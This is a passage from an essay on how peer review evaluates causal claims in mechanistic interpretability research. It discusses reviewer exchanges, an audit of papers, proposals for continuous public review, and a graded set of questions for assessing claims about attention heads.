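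In the NeurIPS reviews of *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), the first reviewer complained that the paper did not state its method's assumptions, and warned that the findings might not hold without them. One assumption is that no hidden factor influences both the component under study and the output. The reviewer suspected that residual connections, which carry information around a component, could violate it.

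The authors answered that these assumptions are necessary only when researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, but a model can process the same prompt with and without an intervention, so they said they had observed every outcome they needed. The reviewer accepted most of the reply and recommended a clear acceptance. The NeurIPS meta-review praised the experiments as thorough and did not mention the dispute.

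The authors were right about the size of the effect, because running the model twice rules out the hidden differences between groups that can bias studies of people. But it doesn't establish what the effect means, which Lin and Liu's identification assumptions are meant to address. About six years before Lin and Liu, the reviewer had asked for explicit assumptions, but the exchange ended once the authors showed that they could measure the effect directly.

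The other three reviewers asked about explanation and scope:

- The second asked why certain heads attended to the person who did not fit the stereotype. The authors suggested that this attention might make the model less likely to choose that person, but they offered no test of the idea.
- The third doubted that results from such simple sentences would generalise. The authors reported consistent results from five more models and pointed out that some of their sentences were more complex.
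- The fourth warned that testing every component, and every interaction between components, would take too much computing. The authors promised to discuss the cost. Later work on joint knockouts suggests that leaving out interactions can also change the conclusions.

### What the reviewers did not ask

None of the seven NeurIPS reviewers asked for a comparison with randomly chosen heads, although this is now a common way to defend a selection. They also didn't ask for a different cut-off for selecting heads. The closest request was for models trained with a different number of heads, which would not test the cut-off. Their most useful requests were for separate data, more models and explicit assumptions.

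These three papers are a small and unrepresentative sample. All were accepted and became well known, so they provide no evidence about the claims reviewers reject. Two also came before most research on circuits in language models, and reviewers today may ask for different tests.

Conferences have continued to accept papers with strong causal wording. ICLR selected *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, for an oral presentation, which only a small share of papers receive. The paper attributes a model's ability to find information in a long text largely to a special type of head. A later experiment on the model OLMo-2 supports part of this claim. Masking 87 of these heads lowered recall from 100% to zero, while masking matched random heads had no effect. This is good third-rung evidence on Huang's ladder of claims, because it shows that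 recall depends on these heads. "Mechanistically explains" is a fifth-rung claim, which also requires evidence of how the heads produce the answer.

The abstract of Causal Head Gating, which NeurIPS accepted in 2025, has a similar problem. Nam and colleagues call their labels for heads a "causal taxonomy", although a head's label often changed from one run to the next.

### An audit of causal claims

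In May 2026, Lin and Liu published an audit of how interpretability papers support their causal claims. One coder examined ten papers, including the indirect-object paper. Two other coders then examined 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and publication details. Cohen's kappa measures how far the two coders agreed beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

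| What the coders looked for | Ten papers | Thirty papers | Kappa (thirty papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| A validation score used as causal support | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 to 26 | 0.43 |
| A test that could refute the assumptions | 0, and 3 partial tests | – | 0.52 |

The kappa in the top row measures the coders' agreement on the broader question of whether a paper discloses its assumptions fully, partly or not at all. They agreed that no paper had a dedicated section, but often disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counted as partial disclosure. The range of 19 to 26 comes from settling disagreements about validation scores either strictly or permissively.

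Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately instead of at random, and state that the audit doesn't estimate how common these practices are. They treat the absence of any dedicated section as their most secure finding. For the 30 papers, this absence is weak evidence, because a coder who reads only an abstract can't tell whether the main text contains such a section. The result for the ten papers is more informative because the coder searched their main texts.

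Some individual judgements are also questionable. The audit lists the indirect-object paper as having no test that could refute its assumptions, although the paper includes completeness tests. Lin and Liu describe the experiment as patching ten attention heads, but the circuit has 26.

Under the audit's strict rule, the coders found that two of seven papers on activation patching used a validation score in place of a causal argument, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into simpler features. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patching results have made researchers more careful. Seven papers are too few to establish this, but if Lin and Liu are right, it would be an encouraging sign that criticism changes practice.

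They recommend that conferences add five requirements to their submission checklists. Authors should:

1. State in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or only reporting an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one.
4. For each assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what evidence would count against it.
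5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

The indirect-object paper could have listed its assumptions, such as circuit completeness, and said what the failed completeness tests imply for its causal claim. That would have helped readers more than a longer general section on limitations.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could satisfy the rule with boilerplate that adds nothing. They want reviewers to judge whether the assumptions and tests have substance. This is more work for reviewers and requires some knowledge of the method, so they can't rely on a checklist alone.

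### Review after publication

Peer reviewers can also approve explanations that contradict each other. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two studies of small networks trained on group operations, such as combining two ways of reordering a set of objects. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one mechanism in 2023, Stander and colleagues proposed a conflicting one in 2024, and both papers passed peer review. A third study then concluded that each was partly right, and that differences in method meant their results could not be compared directly.

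The case concerns toy networks rather than attention heads in language models, but it shows a limit of ordinary review. Reviewers assess one paper at a time, usually before anyone has tried to reproduce it. They can check whether the evidence supports the proposed explanation, but they may not know of another explanation that fits the same evidence equally well.

Lan and colleagues propose continuous review on a public platform, where researchers could add replications, failed experiments and comments at any time. They point out that useful checks are often scattered across forums and social media. The causal scrubbing test of the indirect-object circuit, for example, appeared in a comment below a blog post. The platform would also record which claims depend on which results, so readers could see what else is in doubt if an experiment fails. Researchers would get public credit for reviews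 and for partial results that don't merit a paper.

The platform would need many active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet recruited them. Some checking after publication already happens without it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a reproducibility study that itself went through public review, re-examined three studies of attention heads that help settle conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt states. Anthropic has also asked a researcher to publicly assess one of its interpretability papers, though that paper is not about heads. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepted the paper's main claims and described its new tool as useful but limited. Because Anthropic chose the reviewer, such assessments can only supplement independent review.

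### A checklist and its limits

Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool for auditing claims that a small circuit performs a task. A language model reads a written explanation and marks whether it contains clear evidence on ten points. They tried it on a toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit:

| Point on the checklist | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims a minimal or sparse circuit | Pass |
| Evidence of sufficiency | Pass |
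| Evidence of necessity | Pass |
| Small circuit | Pass |
| Holds on new or altered data | Pass |
| Examples not cherry-picked | Pass |
| Causal tests, such as patching or ablation | Pass |
| Comparison with null baselines | Pass |
| Repeated with different random seeds | Fail |
| Other choices explored when components tie during pruning | Fail |

The two failures are useful because a search that returns different heads each time may have found only one of several adequate circuits. The eight passes are less useful because the tool checks only whether an explanation reports a kind of evidence, not how strong that evidence is. An explanation could pass on sufficiency with a high faithfulness score even if that score changed greatly under another test. None of the ten points covers whether each head does the job attributed to it.

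Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say that the results should be only one part of an assessment. In their invented example of a more demanding audit, a hospital is considering a model that flags possible heart attacks. Researchers have identified the components responsible by measuring the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors reproduce the results, then measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent". On this measure, several components have almost no effect or a negative one, so the auditors reject the central claim.

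Anyone using a checklist that required only a causal test would have missed this problem. But the auditors' conclusion depends on what the researchers claimed. If a component raises both labels' logits equally, it would be wrong to credit it with the medical decision, but right to say that it helps the model produce a label at all.

### Questions for a reviewer

Which questions a reviewer should ask depends on how strong the claim is. The table follows the five rungs of Huang's ladder.

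| Claim | Questions for the authors |
|---|---|
| 1. The head's activity goes along with the behaviour | Does the pattern appear on prompts that played no part in finding the head? Is it absent when the behaviour is absent? |
| 2. The head's output contains the relevant information | Does the classifier succeed on new prompts? Does it do much worse on shuffled labels or an untrained model? |
| 3. Disabling the heads changes the behaviour | Did the authors select and test the heads on separate prompts? How many layer-matched random sets did they try? Does the effect persist with other values of k, replacements and measures? |
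| 4. The heads contribute specifically to this behaviour | How much does the knockout harm control tasks that the model can do? Does removing another task's circuit cause the same damage? |
| 5. The heads produce the behaviour by a stated mechanism | Does changing a head's signal change the answer as predicted? Could backup heads or other pathways explain the result? Does the account also predict the model's errors? |

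Authors who can't answer the questions for one rung can often weaken the claim instead of abandoning the paper. For example, if a knockout has a larger effect than its random controls but also harms performance on every other task, they can report that the model needs these heads without claiming that they are specialised. The title and abstract should then make the same limited claim as the results.

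Evidence from the lower rungs does not guarantee the fifth. In a recent experiment on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, researchers tested whether copying a head's output into another prompt would transfer a computation. If the output represents the instruction to perform some operation, for instance, the model should perform that operation in a suitable new prompt. In the roughly eight combinations of model and task that received the full set of controls, the heads' outputs did not transfer the computation cleanly. They either had little effect or changed the model's behaviour more broadly. The method can find at least some transferable signals, because it detected ones already known to carry a task into a prompt that left the task unspecified. A failed transfer does not show that a head has no role, because the head may depend on other activity that the new prompt lacks, but it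 gives reviewers reason to ask for more than a knockout when authors claim that a head carries out a particular computation.
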